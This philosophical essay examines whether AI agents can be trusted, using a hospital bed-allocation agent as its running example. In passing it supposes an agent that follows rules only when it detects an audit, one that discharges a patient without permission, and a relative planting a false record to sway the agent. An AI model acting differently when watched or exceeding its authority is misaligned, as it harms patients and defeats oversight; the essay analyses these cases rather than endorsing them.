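Trusting a person beyond the evidence can make them more likely to prove trustworthy. Philosophers call it therapeutic trust, which H. J. N. Horsburgh discussed in 1960, when someone trusts a person in the hope of making them trustworthy. A shopkeeper may put a convicted thief on the till for this reason. Faulkner points out that she must at least be optimistic about how he will respond. A parent who lends the car to a son with a history of drink-driving, and then lies awake worrying, has entrusted him with the car but no longer trusts him to drive safely.

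In *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008), the philosopher Victoria McGeer argued that trusting someone beyond the evidence can be rational because it can make them more trustworthy. On her view, the trustee sees in the trustor's hope what he could be, and this encourages him to live up to it. Philip Pettit had earlier given a less flattering explanation, that trustees behave well to keep the trustor's good opinion.

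In Coleman's terms, p has to be the chance that the trustee proves trustworthy given that he is trusted. Suppose the shopkeeper gains 1 from an honest assistant and loses 4 to a dishonest one, so hiring the man is worthwhile only if the chance that he will be honest is above 80%. His past suggests a 70% chance, which makes hiring him worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If her trust raises the chance to 85%, hiring him is worth 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

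A shopkeeper who knows this is partly following the evidence, since that includes evidence about how people respond to trust. But she can rarely know how this man will respond, and if she treats her trust purely as a technique, he may notice her watching the till. McGeer's argument therefore works best for a trustor who doesn't have the figures.

### Whether an artificial agent could respond to trust

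McGeer's argument covers the bed agent only if the agent can detect that someone trusts it and chooses better as a result. A printed scoring chart can do neither, but an agent built on a language model might do both, because the text it receives affects what it does. Chen has suggested designing rewards for learning agents with this in mind. However, an agent that follows the hospital's rule only when it recognises an audit would behave worse if Dr Lind told it that she trusted it and that nobody would be checking.

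The hospital could test this by experiment, and more easily than with people. It could give fresh copies of the same agent the same invented patients, along with one of four messages: one expressing trust, one expressing distrust, one just asking the agent to take care, and a neutral one as the baseline. The panel would count wrong assignments and, separately, any actions the agent had no authority to take.

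If the message of trust raised the success rate from 90% to 95%, the hospital would need about 435 cases per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer if it tested each message on the same patients. If the message of distrust worked just as well, the agent would not be responding to trust. Trust would probably have added nothing to an ordinary instruction if the request to take care worked just as well. The improvement would also have to appear when the agent had no sign that anyone was testing it.

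If the message of trust passed all these tests, the hospital's software could add it to every request, including those from doctors who thought the agent was dangerous. The shopkeeper would find it harder to express trust she didn't feel, because her assistant sees her every day. The experiment would give Dr Lind a reason to send the message, but no reason to trust the agent more than its new success rate warranted.

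McGeer's mechanism may have more effect on the people who build and maintain the agent. Engineers who know that a hospital is counting on them overnight might test an update more carefully. This would give the hospital a reason to show trust in the firm over months or years, but it would not improve tonight's choice.

### When a leap is cheap

Faith in an agent's performance can still be sensible when little is at stake, mistakes show up quickly, and someone can correct them. A new agent for scheduling routine scans might have the same gain and loss of 1 as before, and so a threshold of 50%. If a clerk can correct nine out of ten bad appointments before they do any harm, the average loss falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about 9%, which almost any agent would meet.

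Quick detection also lets a trustor learn by trusting an agent without evidence. Suppose the scheduling agent has no record, and Dr Lind guesses there is a 20% chance it always chooses well and an 80% chance it always chooses badly. With nobody to correct the appointments, using it for one night is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. But if she can see the result the next morning and has 100 nights ahead of her, she will keep a good agent and drop a bad one after a single mistake. The trial is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2. If she needed five nights to notice a bad agent, it would still be worth 16.

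The same sum for the intensive-care bed, where a wrong choice loses 20, gives 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. A leap of faith therefore still has a positive expected value, but only if she can tell the next morning whether the agent chose correctly, which the patients' survival rarely shows. If she took five nights to notice, the trial would be worth 20 − 80 = −60. The sum also adds together different people's gains and losses, although a patient who dies on the first night gets nothing from the 99 nights that follow.

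The hospital can also get the information without taking the leap, by running the agent silently alongside the doctors for 100 nights and having the panel compare their choices. Patients would miss any benefit the agent might have brought in that time, but the trial would put nobody at risk. It can't show how nurses would respond to the agent's decisions, and it may not include a train crash, but the hospital would have to take much less on faith.

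Where the hospital still trusts the agent partly on faith, it can limit what depends on that faith. Schwartz and colleagues note that letting an agent read data is generally safer than letting it write data, because reading changes nothing, and that a person often needs to check changes. They also suggest restricting agents to a pre-approved list of actions. On the night of the crash, the agent could read the casualties' records and rank them by need while a doctor on the ward assigned the beds. The doctor could ignore the ranking if it was plainly absurd.

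### Doctors face new cases too

A defender of the agent can reasonably reply that no record covers a new kind of decision, whoever makes it. The junior doctor has never handled a train crash either, and a hospital that relied only on staff who had would have to turn casualties away when one happened. If Dr Lind may trust the doctor beyond the evidence, it seems unfair to forbid the same trust in the agent.

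The reply is right that Dr Lind can't avoid going beyond the record when nobody can hold the beds. But trusting the agent may take her further beyond it than trusting the junior doctor. She knows a good deal about how doctors behave when they can't handle a case. Many slow down, ask a nurse or ring a consultant, and she may have seen this junior do so on other difficult nights. She has no comparable experience of how this agent fails. Hospitals that share the agent's software would also share its faults, whereas a hundred junior doctors are less likely to make the same mistake.

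Sometimes the comparison will favour the agent. If the hospital has staged hundreds of realistic crashes and the agent has handled them well, while the junior doctor qualified in August and tends to freeze, Dr Lind would need more faith to rely on the doctor. In either case she is comparing indirect and incomplete evidence. She can't use faith to make the comparison, because on Faulkner's account she could have just as much faith in the worse decision-maker. If the evidence about the two is equally thin, she has reason to choose the one whose mistakes someone on the ward is more likely to catch.

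## Trust as an emotion, and emotional cues from machines

Instead of comparing the agent with the junior doctor this carefully, Dr Lind may just feel at ease about leaving the beds to one of them and uneasy about the other. Some philosophers hold affective accounts of trust, on which trust is a feeling of this kind, either an emotion or an emotional attitude towards the trustee. Beliefs about the trustee often accompany the feeling, but a person can have either without the other.

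### Optimism, shared values and security

Jones set out the best-known affective account in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996). In her view, trusting someone means feeling optimistic about that person's goodwill and competence in some area. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trustor also expects the trustee to be "favorably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones added this condition because people can welcome such optimism without wanting to be counted on. Your neighbour may be pleased that you think her kind and capable, but still be annoyed to learn that you told the school she will collect your son. Jones later dropped goodwill from her account but still treated trust as an affective attitude.

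The philosopher Bernd Lahno considers trust an emotional attitude, by which he means a general pattern in how someone perceives the world. The trustor regards the trustee as someone to thank or resent, rather than as an object whose behaviour she has to predict. She also sees the two of them as acting on shared values or norms. This affects what she believes and how she judges results. If a colleague Dr Lind trusts gives the bed to the patient she would have passed over, she sees a difference of judgement between two people who want the same thing, whereas she is more likely to see carelessness if she distrusts him.

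Becker (1996), in *Trust as Noncognitive Security about Motives*, described a kind of trust that is a sense of security about other people's motives and need not be directed at anyone in particular. He called it noncognitive because it does not consist of beliefs about those motives. A doctor with this kind of trust starts a night shift without wondering whether any of her colleagues, including those she has never met, mean harm, though she may still doubt that some of them are good at their jobs.

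Baier thought trust was hard to classify in this way. She said it has a special "feel", which people notice mostly when they lose it, for instance when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. But she thought it also includes a belief, usually unspoken, in the other person's goodwill and competence.

### How trust selects its own evidence

One argument for affective accounts of trust is that trust directs attention the way emotions do. Suppose a friend is an hour late for dinner. If you trust her, you think of the traffic, but if you don't, you remember the other times she kept you waiting and decide that she has no regard for your feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's remark that trusting "gives rise to selective interpretation", which means that the trustor can be fooled. The explanation you choose becomes part of what you believe about your friend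 and affects how you explain her next late arrival. Jones calls this affective looping, in which an emotion shapes how a person reads the evidence and that reading sustains the emotion.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose Dr Lind reviews the agent's last 100 nights by herself. The agent clearly chose well on 80 and clearly badly on 4. The other 16 are ambiguous, because the patient given the bed died and nobody can say whether the other patient would have gained more. If she trusts the agent, she attributes the 16 deaths to illness and gets a success rate of 96%, just above her threshold of 95%, which will strengthen her trust. If she distrusts it, she blames it for all 16 and gets 80%, which will strengthen her distrust.

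A defender of the belief account could say that beliefs do this too, and sometimes rightly. If Dr Lind already has good evidence that the agent is right 97% of the time, illness probably does explain an ambiguous death. But she would be mistaken to then count that death as new evidence that the agent is reliable. People make this mistake with many kinds of firm opinions, so looping alone doesn't show that trust is an emotion.

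Jones (2012), in *Response to Nancy Daukas*, gives a further reason, arguing that emotions, unlike beliefs, control which facts come to mind. Smokers know that smoking is dangerous, but they aren't thinking about it as they reach for another cigarette. Health authorities put gruesome pictures on the packet to frighten them, so that the thought becomes hard to avoid. Smokers learn little from the pictures that they didn't already believe. If Jones is right, two doctors could have the same beliefs about the agent and still differ in whether they ever think about its possible mistakes.

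### Distrust that outlasts belief

Her main argument concerns feelings that persist against a person's own judgement. She borrows an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, about a woman who fears all dogs after a traumatic experience with one. The woman fears even Fido, who is old, arthritic and toothless, although she judges him harmless.

Jones argues that the woman doesn't secretly believe Fido is dangerous. Believing something involves a whole set of dispositions, such as being ready to assert it, to draw conclusions from it and to protect people accordingly. The woman keeps away from Fido, but she doesn't warn the neighbours or tell anyone that he is dangerous, so she lacks too many of these dispositions to count as believing it. It doesn't help to say that she unconsciously believes Fido is dangerous while consciously believing he isn't. That would accuse her of contradicting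 herself, and the only evidence for the unconscious belief would be the fear it was meant to explain. Jones compares emotions to optical illusions. A straight stick half under water still looks bent after you have learned that it is straight.

Jones's topic in this paper is trust in one's own intellect. Many feminist philosophers have told her about crises of confidence in their careers, and she thinks that listing your prizes does little to end one. The possibility of error stays at the front of your mind, and that is enough to make you hesitate, defer when others disagree and brood on your competence, whatever you believe about it. Conversely, some people accept the research on implicit bias but remain confident, in each particular case, that their own judgement is sound.

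Jones thinks that trust in other people works in a similar way. Dr Lind, who accepts the audits but can't leave the ward, may be an example with a machine. If she would recommend the agent to a colleague at another hospital who is thinking of buying it, she resembles the woman with Fido. If she would advise against it, she probably never believed the audits.

Jones narrows the dispute by conceding that a belief usually accompanies the feeling of trust, and she admits that she was too quick to dismiss accounts on which trust must include a belief. She also concedes that a person can override a feeling, though with difficulty. This is easier from a neutral position, which is possible because trust and distrust exclude each other but a person can have neither. Dr Lind may therefore not need to feel warmly about the agent. If her dread faded to indifference, the audits could guide her.

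### Keren's reason not to look

Keren, in *Trust and Belief*, agrees that trust involves more than a belief, but he thinks the other part is a response to a reason. In one of his examples, a shop owner has to leave an employee alone with the till. If she turns on a camera to watch him, she doesn't trust him not to steal, even if she firmly believes he won't. To trust him, she has to believe that he is trustworthy, see this as a reason not to take precautions against him, and respond to that reason.

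Keren calls such reasons preemptive, a concept he takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An officer's order, for example, gives a soldier a reason to set aside his own view of what he should do. Likewise, the employee's trustworthiness gives the owner a reason to set aside the thought that a camera would be safer. The owner's motive therefore matters as much as her behaviour. Filming the shop only to train future staff would not show distrust, nor would forgetting to turn on the camera because she is nervous show trust.

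This is why keeping a spare ventilator on the ward is compatible with trusting the agent. The ventilator guards against the patient's illness, which will remain even if the agent chooses correctly. A nurse who phoned Dr Lind about every choice, however, would be guarding against the agent.

Keren thinks his account explains trust's resistance to evidence better than Jones's does. Suppose two parents at a show learn that their child has been crying. One says they can trust the babysitter, so they should stop thinking about it and watch the show. That parent is citing trust as a reason to dismiss the evidence. Someone who fears a little dog called Snoopy may also overlook the evidence of her many harmless encounters with him. But when a friend reminds her of those encounters, she doesn't claim that her fear is a good reason to ignore them.

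Keren also points out that although trust resists evidence, people often lose it when they examine their grounds for it, whereas fear usually survives such an examination. He explains this by treating the examination as a precaution. A trustor who insists on going over the evidence again is already trusting less, much as if she had turned on the camera.

The babysitter example is a difficulty for Jones, since a feeling by itself doesn't seem to justify looking away. But she can explain the fragility of trust at least as well as Keren. On her account, distrust keeps a person's attention on the possibility of failure. Someone who reviews all the ways a babysitter might fail directs her own attention there, which should weaken a trust that consists largely in feeling safe.

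Keren's account explains taking another person's word better than the view that trust is an emotion does. If you take a colleague's word that a patient has pneumonia, you always believe that he has it, whereas emotions only tend to produce beliefs. The woman with Fido fears him without believing that he is dangerous. If trust were like fear in this respect, you could take your colleague's word about the pneumonia and still not believe her.

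Keren also notices that two people can knowingly rely on each other's opinions but can't both knowingly take each other's word. Two doctors who examine a patient separately and then compare their diagnoses each gain evidence from the other. But if Tim believes the diagnosis because Tom does, and Tom believes it because Tim does, neither can keep believing it on that basis once he learns of the other's reason. Keren explains that taking someone's word means setting aside one's own assessment of the evidence, and Tim and Tom have both done that.

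A hospital could fall into the same circle with an artificial agent. Suppose the agent chooses correctly between two patients 90% of the time and a junior doctor 85%, their mistakes are independent, and each patient is equally likely to be the correct choice. When they separately pick the same patient, they are right about 98% of the time. If the doctor has only copied the agent's ranking into her notes, they are right just 90% of the time. If the agent then reads her notes as a second opinion, it may become more confident even though she made no judgement of her own.

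Keren also tests affective accounts of trust with the case of Mrs Barnes, who has always doubted her faithful husband. Counselling makes her feel optimistic about him, but she still has grave doubts and believes deep down that they are justified. If Mr Barnes found out, he could fairly complain that she didn't trust him. Jones might wonder whether anyone with such grave doubts really feels optimistic, but most of us would probably side with Mr Barnes.

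Dr Lind's behaviour on the ward is harder for Keren to explain. He can say that she doesn't trust the agent, because she takes precautions despite her belief, and he recognises that fear can make people take precautions they themselves consider irrational. But this only classifies her state. Jones explains that her belief has so little effect because the agent's possible mistakes keep occurring to her. An affective account also fits infants better. A baby seems to trust its mother, but it can hardly see itself as having a reason to refrain from precautions.

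So Keren is more convincing about trust that a person would defend if asked, and Jones is more convincing about trust and distrust that people find themselves with. Their accounts suggest different remedies. If Dr Lind lacks the belief, the hospital should show her better evidence. If she has the belief but lacks the feeling, Jones would expect her to need to change her habits slowly. She might spend a few weeks on the ward while the agent chooses and she keeps the final say, and then try leaving for ten minutes.

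### What a feeling of trust has to fit

None of this settles whether an artificial agent could deserve such a feeling. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear of a bear is fitting if the bear is dangerous. The object need not feel anything, so fear of an icy road can be fitting too. Gratitude seems to require more of its object. If a boulder stops your car from rolling into a river, you may be very glad it was there, but it would be odd to feel grateful to it.

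It is therefore easy to confuse the question of whether Dr Lind's emotional trust in the agent could be fitting with the question of whether the agent would need emotions of its own to deserve it. Knowing that trust is an emotion doesn't answer the second question, because different emotions, such as fear and gratitude, require different things of their objects. We also need to know how trust presents the trustee.

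Affective accounts of trust differ on whether it is appropriate to trust an agent without feelings. In Jones's account of self-trust, people who trust themselves experience a situation as safe. If trusting an agent involved only that, trust would be appropriate for any agent that was in fact safe to leave in charge, with or without feelings. The sense of security Becker describes is about motives, so it would be appropriate only for an agent that had motives, or perhaps for the people who built it. In Lahno's account, the person who trusts sees the trustee as acting on values they share. An agent would then need values that guide its actions, and whether anything could have such values without feelings is an open question. Jones's 1996 account requires goodwill, so the answer depends on whether goodwill has to include friendly feeling or conscientiousness is enough.

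The same uncertainty affects accounts on which trust requires a belief, since a belief can be about someone's emotions. Your belief that your brother is fond of you, for example, is true only if he feels that fondness. Keren understands trustworthiness as competence, goodwill and responsiveness to the trustor's dependence. His belief account therefore requires more of a machine than an affective account on which trust only presents the situation as safe.

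As with belief, the benefits of feeling trust are irrelevant to whether the agent will choose well. Feeling secure about the agent might steady Dr Lind's hands in theatre even when the agent was about to choose badly.

### Compassion on cue

People may feel trust towards a machine for reasons unrelated to whether it deserves trust. Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that a machine's displays of emotion, such as compassion and guilt, have this effect.

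Masotti begins with trust between people. Suppose your car breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers offer to help, one with a warm smile and a tone of concern, the other with a blank face and a monotone. If you knew nothing else about them, you would probably trust the first, because someone who cares about you is likely to try harder. Signs of guilt similarly affect whether we trust someone who has wronged us. If a friend who has gossiped about you says in a flat voice that she is sorry and won't do it again, you will doubt her promise. Masotti cites research in which apologies did more to bring about forgiveness when they conveyed guilt. Some people fake these cues, but he thinks such manipulators are rare enough for the rest of us to keep using the cues.

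People read machines by the same rules. In a 2023 study by Colombatto and Fleming, which Masotti cites, 67% of participants attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Explicit belief may not be necessary. In other experiments, people who rated a computer's performance were too polite to it, as though it might take offence, although they denied that computers have feelings.

In machines, however, emotional displays are not connected to trustworthiness. Masotti calls this the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap. He imagines a man called Alan who tells a chatbot, FriendGPT, about his mental health struggles. It replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been and that it will be there when he needs it, and its avatar smiles reassuringly. Alan begins to trust it for support. A person who said the same thing would often be saying it out of concern for him. FriendGPT produces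 the words whether or not anything in it would lead it to help him, and the company that owns it can shut it down at any time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the strangers who stop for a stranded driver would help, and that 80% of the helpful ones show concern, compared with 20% of the others. Seeing concern raises the chance that a stranger is helpful from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that half of companion apps are helpful, but developers have designed all of them to show concern in every conversation. Seeing concern from an app leaves the chance that it is helpful at 50%, because helpful and unhelpful apps show it equally often.

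Masotti concludes that trust like Alan's is misplaced, meaning that the trustee is not trustworthy. He argues that most current AI systems fail on each of the main views of trustworthiness, whether it requires the right motives, a response to being relied on, or shared values. This argument would apply equally if FriendGPT had a blank screen and a monotone voice. The emotional display creates a separate problem because it gives Alan's trust poor support. Even if FriendGPT deserved his trust, its smile would not be evidence that it did.

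Keeping the two apart strengthens Masotti's answer to people who care only about reliability. They may say that it doesn't matter whether Alan's trust is misplaced if FriendGPT will keep supporting him. Masotti replies that Alan has mistaken the display for a sign of reliability. This reply holds whatever one thinks trustworthiness requires.

It also applies to the bed agent. Suppose it discharges a third patient without permission, then writes that it feels terrible and will never do so again. The same apology from a junior doctor would give the staff some reason to trust the doctor again, because guilt is painful and people try to avoid feeling it twice. The agent's apology doesn't show that the way it makes decisions has changed. Before the staff forgive it, they should ask the engineers what they have changed and how the agent did when they tested it on similar cases. Even a sincere apology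 supports trust only in the kind of behavior it concerns. As Masotti notes, a friend's guilt about gossiping gives you no reason to trust her with your pets.

Compassion is a doubtful reason to trust an agent with this decision anyway. Both patients are suffering, and the hospital's rule is to compare how much the bed would help each of them. An agent that wrote movingly about the woman's pneumonia might reassure her family, but this would give Dr Lind no reason to think it had weighed the man's head injury properly.

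One of two remedies Masotti considers is a regular alert reminding users that their companion has no feelings. He doubts this would do much, citing a study of thirty children who met a robot called Cog. A developer spent half an hour showing them that it was a list of instructions scrolling on a screen, but within minutes they were competing for its attention again. Adults may be less easily drawn back, but the people who were polite to a computer also knew it was a machine.

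The other remedy is to match the display to the behaviour, so that an agent shows concern only if it is going to help. Masotti thinks this would be hard in practice, because emotional displays mean different things in different cultures and a company can always change or withdraw its product. Many users were distressed, for example, when the companion app Replika lost some of its features.

The hospital could apply a modest version of this remedy to the bed agent. It could let the agent write "I am worried about this choice" only on nights when the agent's measured error rate was high, and check that the warnings matched the error rate, as it would check any other statement of confidence. Dr Lind could then take the word "worried" as a warning that the agent was more likely to be wrong.

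### Empathy before evidence

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, defends trust in robots and AI systems and thinks that it begins with empathy. People first form an empathic relation with a machine and perceive it as a minded other, or more precisely a pseudo-other, for which Safdari coins the word "otheroid". A basic form of trust then grows out of a long history of interaction. Safdari denies that trust starts from reliability, whereas opponents of trust in machines, such as Ryan, usually argue that machines lack whatever would turn reliability into trust.

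This is a plausible description of how people come to trust machines, and it fits the affective accounts well, since few people who confide in a chatbot check its error rate first. It also weakens the claim that trust in a machine is impossible because nobody feels betrayed by one. The Replika users seem to have felt something worse than the irritation people feel when a device breaks, though some of them may have felt betrayed by the company rather than the app.

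But Masotti could accept nearly all of it. He too thinks that people respond to machines as if they had minds and come to trust them as a result, and this worries him. Explaining how trust arises doesn't show that the machine deserves it. Calling the machine a pseudo-other makes this clearer, since a pseudo-other may prompt the same feelings as a person but lack what makes those feelings fitting.

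The history of interaction looks more promising, because it can supply evidence. After a year of working with the agent, Dr Lind may know that it does badly with children and that its rankings are less dependable when the laboratory is slow. But the year also makes the agent feel familiar, and that feeling can persist when the evidence no longer applies. If the supplier replaced the underlying model but kept the name, voice and screen layout, she would probably still feel that she knew the agent, even though much of what she had learned about its weaknesses would be out of date.

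### Feeling safe enough to leave

The selective attention that comes with trust is risky in critical decisions, because the people who rely on the agent most comfortably are the least likely to notice when it starts to go wrong. Asking them to reconsider may not help much. Jones describes a finding from the psychology of judgement that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. If Dr Lind is asked whether the agent is reliable with head injuries, she may answer from how she feels about the agent and think she has checked its reliability.

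Yet the surgeon can't do without the attitude altogether. If she keeps wondering about the beds upstairs, she endangers the patient in front of her. If she interrupted the operation to examine each of the agent's choices, she would be making the choices herself and would gain little from having delegated them. Keren's reason against taking precautions lets her put the question aside for two hours and defend doing so.

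The hospital can keep this benefit and reduce the drawback by having different people rely on the agent and check it. Dr Lind relies on it at night. In the daytime, reviewers who weren't on duty judge a mixture of its choices and doctors' choices without knowing which are which, so their feelings about the agent can't affect how they mark it. If they still can't decide about the 16 ambiguous nights, they should report the success rate as a range from 80% to 96%, and Dr Lind would learn that she can't tell from the record whether the agent meets her threshold.

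Dr Lind can also decide in advance what should interrupt her. Parents who ignore news of a crying child would still respond to news of a fire, and that doesn't mean they trust the babysitter any less. Besides asking the ward to call her for a train crash, she might ask it to call her if the agent discharges anyone. She would make these rules at noon, when she isn't operating and can think about the agent's weaknesses. A nurse could then call her at three because the rules require it, without either of them first having to become suspicious of the agent.

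Feelings can be evidence. Jones points out that an emotion that persists against a person's judgement is sometimes right, because the person has sensed something that their judgement missed. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about one of the agent's choices before she can say why. The hospital could ask nurses to record their unease at the time and later compare those nights with the others. If the agent was wrong on 12% of the uneasy nights and 2% of the rest, the nurses have noticed something that isn't in the agent's records, and an uneasy nurse should have someone to call. If the two rates are the same, the nurses' unease doesn't help predict the agent's mistakes.

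If hospital staff feel too safe relying on the agent, another lecture on error rates will probably achieve little, because they already know the rates. The hospital could instead appeal to their emotions, as warnings on cigarette packets do. In a drill with invented patients, staff would watch the agent give the last bed to the wrong patient and then have to deal with the consequences.

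## Whether trust needs goodwill, commitment or responsibility

A drill may change how the staff feel about relying on the agent, but they may also think the agent owes the patients a careful choice. Philosophers call this a normative expectation, which means thinking that someone ought to do something rather than predicting that they will. A teacher who predicts that a pupil will be late again can still expect him to be on time in this sense, and can tell him off when he isn't. Many philosophers think that trust is reliance plus either a normative expectation or an assumption about the trustee's motives, but their proposals differ widely in what a machine would need in order to be trusted.

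### Goodwill

Baier's proposal that trust means counting on the trustee's goodwill also explains betrayal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought it fitting to feel betrayed by someone you had relied on to act out of goodwill, rather than out of selfishness or habit born of indifference.

But people often trust without assuming goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism. The woman with pneumonia, who has never met Dr Lind, can trust her without assuming that Dr Lind has any particular feeling for her.

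People can also rely on goodwill without trusting. Holton's example is a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's kindness to get her money. The injured man's brother could treat the bed agent in the same way. If he knows that the agent readily acts on anything it reads about a patient in danger, he might get a false note into the records saying that the man will certainly die on the ward. He would be relying on whatever in the agent most resembles kindness, but he wouldn't be trusting the agent. The philosopher Zac Cogley therefore adds that the trustor must believe that the trustee owes her goodwill, which excludes the trickster because he doesn't think his victim owes him any.

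What an agent would need to have goodwill depends on how broadly we use the word. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the agent would need feelings towards the patients. If it also covers conscientiousness, the agent would need a stable concern for their lives that guides its choices whether or not anyone is checking. The second requirement is easier to test, and an agent that follows the hospital's rule only during audits would fail it. Jones at first favoured the broad reading but later gave it up because it makes goodwill a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, including those unrelated to the trustor. For example, an agent that always tried to save the hospital money would have a positive motive of some sort, but the patients would be unwise to trust it.

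### Holton's participant stance

Holton's own account doesn't require the trustor to assume any motive. He borrows the idea of a participant stance from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. When we take this stance toward someone, we treat them as a person to thank or resent, much as on Lahno's account. For Holton, trusting someone means relying on them while taking this stance, ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

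The main difficulty is that we take this stance towards nearly every adult we deal with, including those we merely rely on. Suppose a porter pushes a coffee trolley past the theatre at about four each morning, and Dr Lind has started planning her break around him. She could resent him for many things, but he wouldn't betray her by taking another corridor tonight, because he never said he would come. Holton could answer that she isn't ready to feel betrayed by the porter and so doesn't trust him. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain when such readiness would be reasonable.

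Betrayal may also be too strong a word for many failures of trust. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) gives the example of trusting a student to attend an online office hour and feeling slightly annoyed when she doesn't show up.

People can take the participant stance towards something with no special capacities, as they do when they get angry at a printer. But the stance is appropriate only if the agent can understand a complaint and answer for what it did. An agent built on a language model can do part of this. If a nurse complains that it ignored a blood test, it can identify the mistake, apologise and check blood tests for the rest of the night. If resentment is mainly a demand that someone acknowledge a wrong and act differently, the agent can partly meet it, but only for as long as the change lasts. Resentment may also be meant to make the wrongdoer feel the wrong, which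 is impossible if the wrongdoer has no feelings.

### Being moved by someone's dependence

On trust-responsive accounts, the trustee has to treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what that person is counting on her to do. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes Jones's 2012 definition. Under that definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would take the fact that A is counting on her "to be a compelling reason for acting as counted on". B must therefore be able to recognise that A is counting on her, and roughly for what.

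Faulkner similarly argues that the trustor expects the trustee to be moved by knowing that she depends on him, perhaps through one of the motives that McGeer and Pettit describe.

Jones's later definition doesn't mention feelings, so an agent could come fairly close to meeting it. Suppose the bed agent takes more care when more depends on it, running one check when a doctor will review its choice and three when nobody can. If it gets 10% of cases wrong before checking, and each check catches half of the remaining mistakes, its error rate is 5% on reviewed nights and 1.25% on nights like Dr Lind's.

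We would still want to know why the agent does so. If an engineer wrote the rule "three checks when there is no reviewer", the engineer treated Dr Lind's dependence as a reason, and the agent only carries out the rule. It would be more natural to credit the agent with treating dependence as a reason if it also took extra care in situations no engineer had listed, such as a night when the telephones fail and the nurses can't call anyone. Even then, it might only have learned that such cases tend to be marked more strictly.

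The strongest objection to these accounts is that some trustees ought not to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. Both patients' families are counting on whoever assigns the bed, but a doctor who treated one family's hopes as a compelling reason to give their relative the bed would be less trustworthy. A defender can reply that the families are entitled to count only on a fair decision, and that the doctor should be moved by that. But she ought to be just as careful with an unconscious patient who has no relatives and has never heard of her. We trust such a doctor partly because her care doesn't depend on whether anyone is counting on her.

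### Commitment

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), the philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed an account of trust that requires no particular motive in the person trusted. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Donati quotes her example of a precious vase. If you agree to look after it and carelessly break it, she may demand an apology, but it would be inappropriate to demand one from a shelf that collapses under it.

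On this account, Dr Lind neither trusts nor distrusts the porter to bring coffee, because he has no commitment to bring it. The account also explains distrust, which Hawley thought other accounts had neglected. Dr Lind distrusts a colleague to cover her shift if she believes he has a commitment to cover it but won't rely on him to do so. A doctor who assigns beds well because of professional pride or fear of losing her licence can still meet her commitment to the patients.

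One objection is that people seem to trust even when nobody has committed to anything. The philosopher Andrew Kirton makes it with a case about a shipwreck. Suppose a passenger who can barely swim reaches floating wreckage on which a stronger passenger is already sitting. They have never met, and he has promised her nothing. She holds out her hand and trusts him to pull her up. If he looked at her and pushed her away, she would feel far worse than disappointed.

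A defender of Hawley could say that we all have a standing commitment to help a drowning person when we easily can. This seems reasonable, since many of our commitments come with a role or situation and we never put them into words. However, if a person can have a commitment without taking it on, the word means much the same as "moral obligation".

On the narrow reading, a machine would have to be able to undertake to do something, while on the wide reading it would have to be able to have moral obligations. Dr Lind could trust the agent on either reading just by believing that it had a commitment, but if it had none, she would be mistakenly treating an object as if it could owe her something.

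### Ryan's argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses the motives and obligations that such accounts require to argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust. He sorts accounts of trust into rational ones, on which trust is a prediction, affective ones, on which the trustee acts out of goodwill, and normative ones, on which the trustee has a commitment to the relationship. His argument runs roughly as follows:

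1. If A trusts B to do X, then A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent and is vulnerable to B. B could also betray A, and A thinks that B will act out of goodwill or a normative commitment.
2. People can be confident in an AI system, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to it.
3. Goodwill requires the trustee to feel something about the trust placed in it, and AI systems have no feelings.
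4. A normative commitment requires a trustee that understands what the trustor expects, is free to act on it and can properly take the blame for a breach. AI systems cannot take the blame.
5. Only a full moral agent can betray someone, and AI systems are not moral agents.
6. AI systems therefore meet only the requirements of the rational account, which ignores motives.
7. An account that ignores motives describes reliance, which is not a kind of trust.
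8. So people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it. And since only something that people can trust can deserve their trust, AI can't be trustworthy.

Ryan adds that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, makes machines seem human and diverts responsibility from the companies that develop and use them. He recommends the phrase "reliable AI" and wants the organisations behind the systems to become trustworthy.

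The first step of Ryan's argument has a gap. He says his conditions come in degrees and that an attitude must contain "many of these components" to count as trust. By his own account, AI can satisfy three of the five, so he needs the stronger claim that the other two are essential. He supports that claim mainly with cases about betrayal.

One of these cases comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, but Johnny refuses to drive through a red light because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan takes this as evidence that machines can only disappoint us. But a human chauffeur who refused for the same reason wouldn't have betrayed Tavani either,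 because chauffeurs don't commit to driving through red lights. So the case doesn't show that Johnny's lack of freedom is what rules out betrayal. A better test would be a robot that said it would drive to the hospital and then went somewhere else.

Ryan also argues that trust can't be a prediction from past behaviour, because people make peace treaties with enemies who have broken earlier ones. People do make such treaties, but a prediction can draw on more than past behaviour. An army that has since run out of ammunition is more likely to keep a truce than it was before, even if it broke the last one. The argument counts against the view that trust is a prediction from past behaviour alone, and defenders of belief accounts can also reject that view.

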